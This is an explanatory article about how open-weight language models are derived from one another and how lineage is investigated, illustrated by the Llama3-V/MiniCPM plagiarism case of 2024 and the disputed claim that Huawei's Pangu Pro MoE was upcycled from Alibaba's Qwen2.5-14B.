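# Disputes over the origin of AI models: Llama3-V and MiniCPM, Pangu and Qwen

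## How one language model is built from another, and what evidence that leaves

Disputes over the origin of AI models concern whether a developer built a model from someone else's and presented the result as its own work. A language model is a program that predicts text piece by piece. Nearly everything it can do is stored in its weights (also called parameters), the numbers, often billions of them, that it learns in training. Many developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These models let a small team start from work that took another company a great deal of computing, and they let outsiders inspect whatever the team releases afterwards.

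In June 2024 the Llama3-V project, promoted by two Stanford undergraduates, turned out to reuse the Chinese model MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed, based on weight statistics, that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, which Huawei denied. Both cases drew wide attention, and both concern lineage, meaning which earlier model, if any, a model's weights came from. A derived model starts training from another model's weights, while a model trained from scratch starts from random numbers.

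Claims about which model another was built from mostly have to be taken on trust. Hugging Face, the company whose website hosts most open-weight models, held about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). Uploaders may name the model they started from, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. More than 60 percent of the models have no documented parent.

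### The parts of an open-weight model

A model repository is a folder of files. The configuration file records dimensions, such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. The model code defines the calculations, and the weight files hold the learned numbers. Hugging Face's *Loading models* compares the architecture to a skeleton and calls a particular set of weights that fits it a "checkpoint". The code and configuration alone produce a model with random weights, and its output is meaningless until someone trains it or loads a checkpoint. Each block of numbers in the weight files has a name that anyone can change. As jifengwu2k (2026) points out in *Hugging Face Model Repositories*, these names are only conventions until code interprets them.

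A language model's tokenizer first cuts text into units called tokens, such as a short word or a piece of a longer one. The tokenizer's files also list special tokens, which, according to Hugging Face, signal things like the beginning of a sentence or the presence of an image. The embedding matrix is a table with one row for each token, and each row is a vector of perhaps a thousand or several thousand numbers.

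The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part multiplies every token's vector by query, key and value matrices (Q, K and V). The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the second token's value the first receives, and an output matrix (O) converts the result back to the common format. The feed-forward part, which usually holds more weights than the attention matrices, then processes each token separately.

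A mixture of experts (MoE) changes only the feed-forward part. It has many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token through a few of them, so the model can hold far more weights than it uses for each token. An ordinary model, which uses all its weights for every token, is called "dense".

A vision-language model adds to a language model a vision encoder, which is a separate network that turns an image into vectors, and usually a small module that fits those vectors to the language model. The encoder can be much smaller than the language model. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* lists 2.5 billion parameters for the encoder in Mistral Large 3 and 673 billion for its language model. Developers often take both the encoder and the language model ready-made, so one product can descend from two earlier models. Two teams that start from Meta's Llama 3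 will have closely similar language-model weights even if neither copied the other.

### Starting from another model's weights

The lightest method is fine-tuning, a fairly short round of further training on examples of the behaviour the developer wants. It can leave the weights almost unchanged. Bin Adil and Aamir compared samples of the weights of Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, a community fine-tune, with those of its parent, Llama-2-7b, and found a cosine similarity of 0.9998. On this scale, 1 means two sets of numbers point in the same direction and 0 means they have no relation.

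Continued pretraining is further large-scale training on general text or on a broad field such as program code. Meta made CodeLlama-7B from Llama 2 this way. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the extra training can run to trillions of tokens. A developer may therefore use more computing on the derived model than was used to train its parent, even though the starting weights came from someone else.

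Upcycling turns a dense model into a mixture of experts. In the original recipe, by Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Upcycling*, the developer copies the attention matrices and the embedding matrix unchanged, copies the feed-forward block once for each expert, adds a router with random weights, and goes on training. Take a toy model with one layer and vectors of four numbers, leaving the embeddings aside:

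| Part | Weights in the dense model | Weights after upcycling to four experts | Source of the new model's numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention matrices Q, K, V, O | 64 | 64 | the dense model |
| Feed-forward block or experts | 128 | 512 | four copies of the dense block |
| Router | none | 16 | random |
| Total | 192 | 592 | |

The new model is three times the size of the old one, and all but 16 of its weights are copies. Before further training, the four experts are identical, so it doesn't matter which of them the router selects. If the router's shares for the chosen experts add up to one, the output is exactly the same as the dense model's. Further training makes the experts differ and changes the attention matrices too, but each attention matrix still corresponds to the one in the dense model it was copied from, so investigators of a suspected upcycling look at attention first.

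Upcycling is attractive because it saves computation. In the experiments of Komatsuzaki and colleagues, a language model built as a mixture of experts from scratch needed about 120 percent of the dense model's original training budget to catch up with the upcycled one. They recommended upcycling to anyone with a pretrained model and a limited budget, and noted that many pretrained models were publicly available. The method has since become routine. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes it as a built-in feature of Megatron Core, NVIDIA's library for training large models.

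Newer methods involve less exact copying. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Marco-MoE*, a project of Alibaba's international commerce arm, openly started from the small dense model Qwen3-0.6B-Base. For the smaller of their two models, they cut each feed-forward block, 3,072 units wide, into eight slices of 384 and expanded these into 232 experts. They also doubled the sliced weights to compensate for the router dividing the output among experts. Then, to make the experts differ from the start, they replaced the weights of randomly chosen units with draws from a normal distribution that had the same mean and variance as the original weights. The resulting model has 8 billion parameters and uses 0.6 billion of them per token. Even before further training, a number-by-number comparison of its experts with Qwen's feed-forward blocks would partly fail. The replacement step would change the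 averages and spreads of the weights much less than the individual values.

### Architecture, code, data and weights

Accusations of copying often confuse four things that two models can share. Of these, shared architecture is the weakest reason for suspicion. Raschka found that Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is basically an enlarged DeepSeek V3, and that Mistral Large 3 has DeepSeek V3's architecture with half as many experts, each twice as large. He still thought Mistral had probably trained its model from scratch, because it uses Mistral's own tokenizer. Mistral AI says it did, on 3,000 NVIDIA H200 chips. The tokenizer argument is reasonable but not proof, since a developer can replace a tokenizer and keep the rest of the model. Zhang and Goldstein designed their comparison method to handle such cases by lining up the embeddings of the tokens that both vocabularies contain.

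Shared code is even weaker evidence of lineage, because reusing code is standard practice. Hugging Face's *Add a model with modular transformers* advises contributors to find a similar model in its library and inherit whatever does not differ. It suggests Llama and Qwen2 among the starting points. A converter then copies the inherited code into the new model's files and changes the names to match. One model family's files can therefore contain another's code as a result of routine development. The reused code is still copyrighted, which matters for licensing.

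Shared training data can make two models behave alike, but Zhang and Goldstein count models as unrelated if they started from different random numbers, no matter how much training data they share. Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an older one, doesn't make the two related in this sense either, because it passes on knowledge and habits of phrasing but no weights. Marco-MoE's developers used a larger Qwen model to rewrite and translate some of the training text, and they also took their starting weights from Qwen3-0.6B-Base. If they had used Qwen only for the text, Marco-MoE might still answer like Qwen in places, but it would not be a derived model.

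A model is derived from another only if the two share weights. Zhang and Goldstein, however, also treat two models as related if both began from the same random numbers, even though neither came from the other. That would be an odd coincidence between rival companies, but it is quite possible within one company.

### Files, behaviour and weights as evidence

Files are the quickest thing to check. Anyone can read a configuration file without downloading the weights, compare tokenizers, or search the code for another model's name. Such a search can show that someone copied a file, and it can prompt an admission. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported that in March 2026 users noticed references to Kimi in Composer 2, a new model from the coding-tool company Cursor, and that Cursor confirmed it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Without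 the admission, the references would have left other explanations open. A copy would have a matching configuration, but so would an independent model of the same design. A mismatch rules out an unaltered copy but not a derivation, since upcycling changes the configuration.

Behaviour is the only evidence available when a developer offers a model through an online service and keeps the weights private. The investigator puts the same questions to both models and looks for answers that an independent model would be unlikely to give. Zhang and Goldstein point to recent findings that models of different origin give nearly identical answers to many open-ended prompts, so general resemblance is weak evidence. Shared mistakes on obscure material are stronger evidence, and shared knowledge from data that only one developer had is the strongest. Even then, the investigator must rule out that the data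 leaked or that the second developer trained on the first model's outputs.

The most direct evidence of lineage comes from comparing the models' weights, which an investigator can do number by number when two models have the same dimensions. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a compressed copy of Mistral-7B-v0.1 with the original and measured a cosine similarity of 0.998. An unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003, a difference too large to be due to chance.

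Comparing weights position by position becomes difficult when a developer has changed the model's shape or rearranged its numbers. For example, a developer can shuffle the units inside a feed-forward block and shuffle the next matrix to match. The model still gives the same output, but the number at almost every position is different. Investigators therefore often compare weight fingerprints, which are statistics computed from each model's weights. One such statistic is the spread of the values in a matrix, which stays the same when the values are reordered. But reducing millions of numbers to a few loses information, so a test may wrongly report two unrelated models as related (a false positive) because they have similar designs and training recipes. A similarity score means little until one knows how unrelated pairs score on the same test, and Bin Adil and Aamir print that background beside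 every result of their tool. They also describe a match cautiously, as weights "statistically consistent with derivation" from the earlier model.

Comparing weights cannot detect distillation. A low similarity score does not prove independence either. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers stretched a 32-layer parent to 48 layers, because the tool cannot yet align models of different depth. A simple similarity score is also the same in both directions, so it cannot show which model came first. Nor can it show whether both came from a third model. Investigators therefore also need release dates and the models' known family history.

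### What open licences allow

Building a model from published weights is usually legal. ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs* lists DeepSeek V3 under the MIT licence and Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0, both of which permit commercial use with few conditions. The MIT licence requires anyone who passes the material on to keep the copyright notice and licence text. Apache 2.0 has similar terms and also requires a notice in every changed file. Some licences are stricter. Llama 4's restricts companies with more than 700 million monthly users, and *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) mentions models that developers release for non-commercial use only. Models are also sometimes stolen. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted an internal Mistral model that had leaked through an employee of one of the company's business partners.

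Where the licence permits reuse, the dispute is about credit. Moonshot did not object to Cursor building Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5. In a public reply reproduced by Willison (2026), it congratulated Cursor and described the use of Kimi K2.5 as part of "an authorized commercial partnership". Users objected that they had to find out about the base model for themselves. Cursor's Lee Robinson answered that the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind the final one. That figure is relevant to how much work Cursor did, but it doesn't change the fact that Composer 2 was built from Kimi K2.5.

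Misrepresenting how a model was trained is a separate issue from breaching its licence. A developer can keep every notice that Apache 2.0 requires and still mislead the public by describing continued pretraining as training from scratch. It can also breach the licence by removing the notices from borrowed code, even if it trained every weight itself.

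## Llama3-V and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, May and June 2024

On 29 May 2024 Siddharth Sharma, Aksh Garg and Mustafa Aljadery announced Llama3-V, an open-weight vision-language model. They said it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4V, Google's Gemini Ultra and Anthropic's Claude Opus, and cost less than $500 to train. Sharma and Garg were computer science undergraduates at Stanford. Aljadery was a computer science graduate of the University of Southern California, according to Zhu and Zhao's *Stanford students apologize for copying Chinese-developed open source AI model* (2024). The announcement quickly passed 300,000 views, and the model reached the top five of Hugging Face's trending list.

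According to the README on the *llama3v* GitHub page, the team connected two existing models, Meta's Llama 3 8B and the image encoder SigLIP, with a new projection layer. They first trained only this layer, on about 600,000 images. Then they kept the layer and the encoder fixed and trained the language model on about a million more images, along with synthetic data from the Yi family of models. The method was ordinary, and starting from two finished models does make training cheap. The README listed the training code as "coming soon".

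On 20 May, nine days before Llama3-V's launch, OpenBMB had released MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Tsinghua University's natural language processing laboratory and ModelBest, a Beijing start-up, had founded OpenBMB to publish open models. The model's card on Hugging Face lists the same two base models, SigLIP and Llama 3 8B (in the version tuned to follow instructions). It reports an average of 65.1 on OpenCompass, a set of 11 benchmarks, against 63.5 for the November 2023 version of GPT-4V. OpenBMB released the code under Apache 2.0 and the weights under a separate licence, which allowed free use for academic research, and commercial use after registration or with written permission. Plagiarism Today's *Stanford University Students Accused of Plagiarizing AI Model* wrongly lists the whole model under Apache 2.0.

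Both models openly started from Llama 3 and SigLIP, so some similarity between their weights would have been normal. The dispute was about what OpenBMB's team had added.

### The complaint and the matching files

A user called pzc163 accused the Llama3-V project of "stealing a lot of academic work" in the title of discussion 23 on MiniCPM's Hugging Face page. The complaint also appeared on GitHub, as issue 196 in OpenBMB's repository. Zeng Guoyang, ModelBest's chief technology officer, later told Yang, Hu and Wang in an interview (*98年“AI天才”、面壁智能CTO曾国洋*) that the company first heard of the matter from GitHub users.

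The complaint began with the code. According to *Did Stanford’s Llama3‑V Steal MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5?*, a blog summary of the evidence by Java Tech Enthusiast, the files that define the two models matched line by line except for variable names. The configuration files also had the same structure, with small changes to a few settings. Those settings included image slicing and a resampler (a module that condenses an image's vectors into a smaller number), but the README mentioned only a projection layer. The matching lines are good evidence that someone copied the code, because two programmers working separately would not write the same lines in the same order. They are weak evidence of copied weights, because Apache 2.0 lets anyone who keeps the notices train a new model with the code. The Llama3-V repository doesn't seem to have kept the notices, since the repository index Ecosyste.ms recorded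 no licence for it.

Swapping code and weights between the two models provided slightly more evidence. Llama3-V's weights ran without any changes in MiniCPM's code, with MiniCPM's configuration. Llama3-V's code could also load and run MiniCPM's checkpoint once someone had renamed the variables in it. Both swaps require every matrix in one model to have a counterpart of the same size in the other. They therefore establish that the architectures are identical, but a model trained from scratch with MiniCPM's code would pass the same test.

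Aljadery said that his project predated MiniCPM's public release and had borrowed only a tokenizer, from the earlier MiniCPM-V project. The tokenizer files were inconsistent with this account. Those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 differ in size and content from those of its predecessor, MiniCPM-V 2, and Llama3-V's appeared to come from the newer version. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) noted that Llama3-V's files also contained the special symbols OpenBMB had newly defined for version 2.5. Such symbols are arbitrary labels, so a second team is very unlikely to invent the same set. Java Tech Enthusiast also describes this tokenizer as unpublished when Llama3-V came out. That is hard to reconcile with the release on 20 May, but the evidence of copying doesn't depend on it, since a published file is easier to copy. The tokenizer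 shows that someone on the Llama3-V project had access to the 2.5 release and that Aljadery's first explanation was wrong, but it doesn't show whether the weights also came from that release.

### The comparison of the weights

*Plagiarism Allegations Between Stanford's Llama3‑V and China's MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5 Model*, another condensed blog account, by IT Services Circle, gives the only direct measurement. The differences between the two models' weights followed a bell curve centred very close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.0014.

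Whether that is small depends on the size of the weights themselves. Suppose the numbers in a matrix have a standard deviation of 0.02, a plausible value for a model of this size, and suppose the differences are unrelated to them. The cosine similarity between the two versions of the matrix is then

0.02 / √(0.02² + 0.0014²) ≈ 0.998.

If the weights are half as widely spread, the result is still 0.990. Unrelated models of the same shape score near zero.

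The shared ancestry complicates this, since two independent fine-tunes of Llama 3 could also be very close to each other. The module that connects the image encoder to the language model is a better test, because neither Llama 3 nor SigLIP contains one. Two teams would each start it from their own random numbers and end up with unrelated weights. The reported figure is not broken down by part, but if it holds for this module too, it is close to conclusive evidence of copying on its own.

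Some observers took the bell curve as a sign that somebody had added random noise to MiniCPM's weights. To test this, someone added a small amount of Gaussian noise to the MiniCPM checkpoint and got a model that behaved almost exactly like Llama3-V. A noisy copy would therefore be enough to explain Llama3-V's behaviour. The test doesn't prove that anyone made one, because a short round of further training can also leave small differences in the weights, scattered around zero. Llama3-V would be a derived model in both cases, but its team would have done training of its own only in the second.

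### The bamboo-slip test

The evidence that drew the most attention came from the Tsinghua bamboo slips, ancient Chinese texts written in ink on strips of bamboo during the Warring States period (475–221 BC). Tsinghua University acquired the slips in 2008. Some later papers mistakenly call them oracle bones, which are much older inscriptions on bone and shell.

Liu Zhiyuan, ModelBest's chief scientist and a professor at Tsinghua, said on the question-and-answer site Zhihu that reading the slips was an experimental feature of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. The team had recently scanned and labelled the training images and had not yet published them, according to Koolearn's *斯坦福AI团队被指抄袭,成员公开道歉* (2024). Li Dahai, ModelBest's chief executive, said the team had spent several months on this work, going character by character. On 2 June ModelBest confirmed that Llama3-V could also read the slips and made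 the same mistakes as MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

According to Java Tech Enthusiast, the test used 1,000 images of bamboo slips. The two models gave identical answers for 87 percent of them, far more than any other pair of models in the comparison. Llama3-V made 236 errors and MiniCPM made 194, and 182 of these overlapped. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | MiniCPM right | MiniCPM wrong | Total |
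|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-V right | 752 | 12 | 764 |
| Llama3-V wrong | 54 | 182 | 236 |
| Total | 806 | 194 | 1,000 |

If the errors had been independent, both models would have failed on about 46 images (23.6 percent of 194). The actual number was four times that. Llama3-V failed on nearly every image that MiniCPM failed on and 54 others, as one would expect from a slightly damaged copy.

The models agreed on about 870 images. Both were right on 752 of these, so they must have given the same wrong answer on the other 118 or so. That is roughly two thirds of the images on which both misread the character.

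Those 118 images matter more than the 752. Two accurate models will agree on most characters because both are right, whatever their origin. But a character can be misread in many ways, and there is no obvious reason for separate models to misread it the same way. Suppose two independent models are each right 80 percent of the time and, when wrong, pick at random among ten look-alike characters. On a given image, both are right with probability 0.64, and both make the same mistake with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.004. If the second model is an exact copy of the first, those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Copying therefore makes a shared right answer only 1.25 times as likely, but a shared mistake 50 times as likely.

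Studies of citations use the same reasoning. *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* reviews a study by Broadus of a book that misquoted a paper's title in its references. Of 148 later papers that cited both the book and the paper, 34 repeated the error. A correct reference doesn't show whether its author looked up the original or copied someone else's list, but a repeated misprint suggests copying.

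The factor of 50 is too high for language models, however, because their mistakes are not independent. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) measured how far the errors of different models overlap when they classify documents. For each pair, it divided the number of documents both models got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. The average was 0.52 in one task, where independent errors would have given about 0.13, and 0.63 in another. On the same measure, the two bamboo-slip readers score 182/248, or 0.73. That is higher, but not by enough for the overlap to settle the matter alone. Some images are hard for every model, and Llama3-V and MiniCPM shared an image encoder that might blur the same strokes.

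It matters that the data was private because models often share mistakes when they learn from similar material, and no other developer should have had this material. Llama3-V's ability to read three quarters of the images therefore needed an explanation even apart from its errors. A leak of the images could explain the ability, but a separately trained model would still have been unlikely to make so many of the same misreadings. Training on MiniCPM's answers could in principle have produced both the ability and the misreadings, but the team would have needed pictures of bamboo slips and a reason to ask about them, and the README mentions synthetic data only from Yi. Such training also would not explain the small differences between the two models' weights.

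The test has two weaknesses. Outsiders could not repeat it, because only ModelBest, a party to the dispute, and its partners at Tsinghua had the images. The comparison with other pairs of models is also less informative than it sounds. Those models had presumably never seen such images in training and would have read them badly, so they were unlikely to agree often. A second model built on Llama 3 and SigLIP and trained separately on the same slips would have been a fairer control, but there was none. In a further test, both models failed in the same ways in an internal MiniCPM mode called WebAgent. This supports the same conclusion, but few details are available.

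### Withdrawal, apology and reactions

Yicai Global's *Stanford AI Team Says Sorry for Plagiarizing LLM Code* reports that the team first hid the model on Hugging Face, citing problems with running it. On Sunday 2 June, Sharma and Garg conceded in a Medium post that "our architecture is very similar" to MiniCPM's, as Peng reported in *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project*. They added that OpenBMB had implemented the idea first and that they had deleted the original model. Their statement acknowledged the similarity in design but did not mention the weights. They later deleted the statement.

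Christopher Manning, the director of the Stanford AI Laboratory, answered Garg's explanation that Sunday with "How not to own your mistakes!", according to Global Times' *Stanford AI project team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese model* (2024). Sharma and Garg posted a fuller apology on X on Monday 3 June. It was already Tuesday 4 June in China, which is why Caixin Global's *Stanford Students Apologize After Being Accused of Copying Chinese AI Model* (2024) gives the later date. They apologised to the MiniCPM team for failing to check that the work was original, and said they had taken down all references to Llama3-V. Garg's version said they took "full responsibility for what happened", as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024).

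They also said that Aljadery had written the code and that their role was to help promote the model on Medium and Twitter. By their account, they had checked recent papers to see whether the work was new, and did not know of OpenBMB's. They had liked the extensions Aljadery described, which built on earlier projects including one they called UHD. This was presumably LLaVA-UHD, a method for handling high-resolution images that MiniCPM's model card lists among the same team's projects. If so, a search starting from that paper would have led them close to OpenBMB. After seeing the accusations on 2 June, they asked Aljadery for proof of originality and the training code, but had no reply when they posted.

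The press found no public reply from Aljadery to their account. He set his X account to private, and his website disappeared. Landian News' *Stanford Undergrads Apologize Amid Accusations of AI Research Plagiarism* pointed out that this left it unclear whether all three had known of the copying or whether he had misled the other two. The evidence from the files and weights cannot settle that because it concerns only the model.

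Li Dahai expressed regret and called for an open and trusting community. He said he wanted his team's work to get attention, "but not in this manner". Liu Zhiyuan was blunter, telling the news agency Xinhua that he was "quite sure" of the plagiarism, according to its report in Shine, *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*. He accused the Llama3-V team of undermining the trust that open-source sharing depends on. He was conciliatory toward the three students, noting that two were undergraduates with a long way ahead of them, and said it would be a great virtue if the students admitted their mistakes and made amends.

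Llama3-V was not an official Stanford project, though many headlines called its developers a Stanford team. "I know nothing here; it seems done by a few undergrads", Manning wrote, adding that only some of them were at Stanford. He praised the open-source work of Tsinghua's language group and called "Fake it before you make it" an ignoble product of Silicon Valley. Times Higher Education also found no link to the university's AI department. It quoted Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, who said that American and Chinese developers borrow from each other all the time and that this is normal "as long as sources are properly credited". ModelBest did not take the matter further. Three weeks later Zeng told Yang and colleagues that it had ended with an emailed apology and the deletion of the code and the model.

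## The claim that Pangu Pro MoE came from Qwen2.5-14B, and Huawei's denial, July 2025

Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025. On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub arguing that the model was an upcycled version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied the claim the next day. HonestAGI relied almost entirely on a statistical fingerprint of the two models' weights. It had no equivalent of the private images that ModelBest had used to test Llama3-V.

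The claim mattered to Huawei because the company designs its own AI processors, called Ascend. According to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, Huawei was trying to show that models trained on Ascend could compete with the world's best while American export controls limited China's access to Nvidia hardware. A strong model that began with Alibaba's weights would be weaker evidence of that than one trained from scratch on Ascend, since some of its ability would come from Alibaba's earlier training.

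### The two models

*Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), the technical report by Huawei's Pangu team, describes a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters that uses about 16.5 billion of them for each token. The team trained it on 13 trillion tokens with about 4,000 Ascend chips. The first 9.6 trillion tokens were general text. The next 3 trillion contained far more science, code and reasoning, and the last 0.4 trillion were the material the team rated highest.

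The main novelty is in the router. Huawei divided 64 experts into eight groups, and for each token the router picks the best expert in each group. If each group sits on its own device, every device gets the same amount of work, whereas an ordinary router can send a token to several experts on one device and leave another idle. Four further experts process every token.

Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B in September 2024, though *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, a Reuters story carried by Dunya News, dates the release to May. Qwen2.5-14B is a dense model. Its Apache 2.0 licence would have allowed Huawei to build on it if Huawei met the terms.

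| | Pangu Pro MoE | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 48 | 48 |
| Hidden size (length of each token's vector) | 5,120 | 5,120 |
| Query heads | 40 | 40 |
| Key-value heads | 8 | 8 |
| Feed-forward width | 1,344 in each expert | 13,824 |
| Vocabulary size | 153,376 | 152,064 |
| Total parameters | 72 billion | 14.7 billion |

The heads are parallel slices of the attention matrices. The first four rows match exactly, but the numbers are not independent. Heads in both models are 128 numbers wide, so a hidden size of 5,120 goes naturally with 40 query heads. Eight key-value heads is a common choice, which Meta also made for Llama 3. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B have the same hidden size and head counts as Qwen2.5-14B, but different numbers of layers.

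Huawei also said the Pangu team chose the model's configuration by simulating candidates with 40 to 64 layers and hidden sizes from 4,096 to 8,192, then picking the one that ran best on two Ascend products. The match with Qwen does make upcycling easy, because Qwen's attention matrices would fit into Pangu unchanged.

The feed-forward layers fit the claim less well. In the original upcycling recipe, each expert is a full copy of the dense block, but Pangu's experts are only 1,344 units wide, while Qwen's block is 13,824. They can't be equal slices of the block either, because 13,824 isn't a multiple of 1,344. A developer could still have filled them with a selection of Qwen's units. The tokenizers also differ. HonestAGI noticed this and guessed that Huawei had given random starting vectors to the tokens that Qwen lacked, which is possible but unconfirmed.

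### How the fingerprint works

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) proposes a four-step test of whether one model started from another's weights.

1. Take the query matrix (Q) in each layer and compute the standard deviation of all the numbers in it. In layer order, these values form the model's standard-deviation curve for Q. Do the same for the key, value and output matrices (K, V and O).
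2. Normalise each curve by subtracting its mean and dividing by its own standard deviation, so that it has mean 0 and variance 1.
3. If one model has fewer layers, stretch its curve to the length of the other by linear interpolation, which fills in new points on straight lines between the old ones.
4. Compute the Pearson correlation between the two models' curves, separately for Q, K, V and O.

For two models with L layers each, and normalised values aₗ and bₗ at layer l, the correlation is

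r = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_L b_L) / L.

A score of 1 means that the two curves have exactly the same shape. A score of 0 means they have no linear relation. Take two invented models with four layers each:

| Layer | Model A, standard deviation | Model B, standard deviation | A normalised | B normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.010 | −1.13 | −1.07 |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.012 | −0.60 | −0.53 |
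| 3 | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 1.53 | 1.60 |

Multiplying the last two columns row by row and averaging the products gives a correlation of 0.99. The weights in model B are only about half to two thirds as spread out as those in model A, but this doesn't affect the score, which compares only the shapes of the curves. Both curves rise towards the last layer, and any two models with this pattern would score highly, whatever their origin. The test is therefore weaker evidence of a shared origin when the curves are less distinctive.

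The method suits a case of suspected upcycling because reordering a matrix's numbers or copying the matrix doesn't change their spread. Yoon and colleagues left out smaller components such as biases, which a developer can easily manipulate.

The fingerprint discards nearly all the detail in the attention matrices of Qwen2.5-14B, reducing about 3 billion numbers to 192, one for each of four matrices in each of 48 layers. Since the matrices in the two models have the same dimensions, an investigator could also compare them directly, as others later did.

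### The scores for Pangu and Qwen

Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O, averaging 0.927. Yoon and colleagues called the similarity "extraordinary" and wrote that the curves were often impossible to tell apart in their plots. Both models have 48 layers, so the result doesn't depend on interpolation.

To show how unusual this was, the paper compared twelve models with each other. Most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Pairs within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, which it attributes to natural variation among models that share training infrastructure and methods.

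That explanation weakens the case against Huawei. If similar training can give two models a score of 0.9 without shared weights, an average of 0.927 is only slightly outside the range, and the score for Q is inside it. Huawei did not have Alibaba's infrastructure, but Alibaba had published Qwen's architecture and code, and a team that followed them closely might get similar curves. If some of the high-scoring Qwen pairs shared weights, the comparison would favour HonestAGI more, but the paper doesn't separate those pairs from the rest.

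The comparison was also narrow. Alibaba made nine of the fourteen models that the paper lists, and three others were Llama 3.1 models or a fine-tune of one. The remaining two were Pangu and OLMoE, a small mixture of experts from the Allen Institute for AI. Of the models compared with Qwen2.5-14B, only Pangu matched its number of layers, hidden size and head counts, so the experiment could not show how much of the high score came from the shared dimensions. A better control would have been a model of the same dimensions that another company had trained from scratch.

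Yoon and colleagues also mention computing p-values, which measure how often chance alone would give a correlation at least as high. The usual calculation treats the 48 layers as independent observations, but neighbouring layers tend to have similar spreads, so they provide less evidence than that. Even a low p-value would only rule out chance, not similar training, as the explanation.

### Checks on models of known origin

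HonestAGI then applied the method to models whose developers had openly named a parent. NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct had almost the same curves as Llama-3.1-70B. Two community fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B, OpenR1-Qwen-7B and OpenThinker3-7B, also had curves close to their parent's. The most relevant check was Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba upcycled from the dense Qwen-1.8B. HonestAGI reported "strong similarities" between those two models but did not give the four correlations it gave for Pangu.

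These checks show that the fingerprint can recognise a derived model, but not how often it would wrongly flag an independent one, which is the question that matters for Huawei. The fine-tunes are also easy cases, because a short round of training barely changes the weights. If Huawei started from Qwen2.5-14B, it then trained the model on another 13 trillion tokens, not far short of the 18 trillion Alibaba used to train the Qwen2.5 family.

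The paper's argument that a fingerprint survives that much training is circular. Yoon and colleagues cite Pangu as proof that the curves persist through 13 trillion tokens (15 trillion in their conclusion), but Pangu is proof of that only if it came from Qwen, which is what they were trying to establish.

They extended the analysis to the feed-forward weights, where Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B again looked "remarkably similar". This would be notable, since experts built from parts of a dense block and then trained separately might drift from the original weights. The only control pair, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2-57B-A14B, differed substantially, but Qwen2-57B-A14B is an older mixture of experts with 28 layers and a different hidden size. This one pair can't establish how similar two independent models of the same depth and width would normally be.

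The paper's limitations section warns only that similar training dynamics could produce coincidental matches in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and it treats the method as reliable for larger ones. The paper was much less cautious in its accusations, alleging fabrication in Huawei's technical report and saying that the main contributors were "probably aware of their misconduct", although correlations between weights can't show what anyone knew.

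### Huawei's statement of 5 July

Huawei's AI research division, Noah's Ark Lab, replied on the messaging service WeChat. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei’s AI Lab Fends Off Accusations It Copied Rival Models* (2025) called this an unusual step for a secretive lab. The lab said it had developed and trained Pangu Pro MoE itself on Ascend hardware, and that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", as translated in a Reuters report printed in The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025).

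The lab also pointed to its architectural innovations, especially its grouped experts, and said it welcomed constructive feedback. It acknowledged that some basic components used code from other open-source models. *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* (Zhang, 2025) quotes the lab as saying that it had followed the licences and "clearly marked copyright declarations". The lab added that such reuse was common in the open-source community. Dunya News noted that the lab did not name the models whose code it had used.

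The statement directly denied the central claim, and it came from the only party that knew how the training had begun. It also fits the technical report, which describes three phases of pretraining and mentions no earlier model. The design of the router is a weaker argument, because a developer can add a new router to upcycled weights as easily as to random ones. In the passages the press quoted, the lab did not dispute or explain the correlations. It also did not offer training logs or early checkpoints, which could have shown whether the weights started out random.

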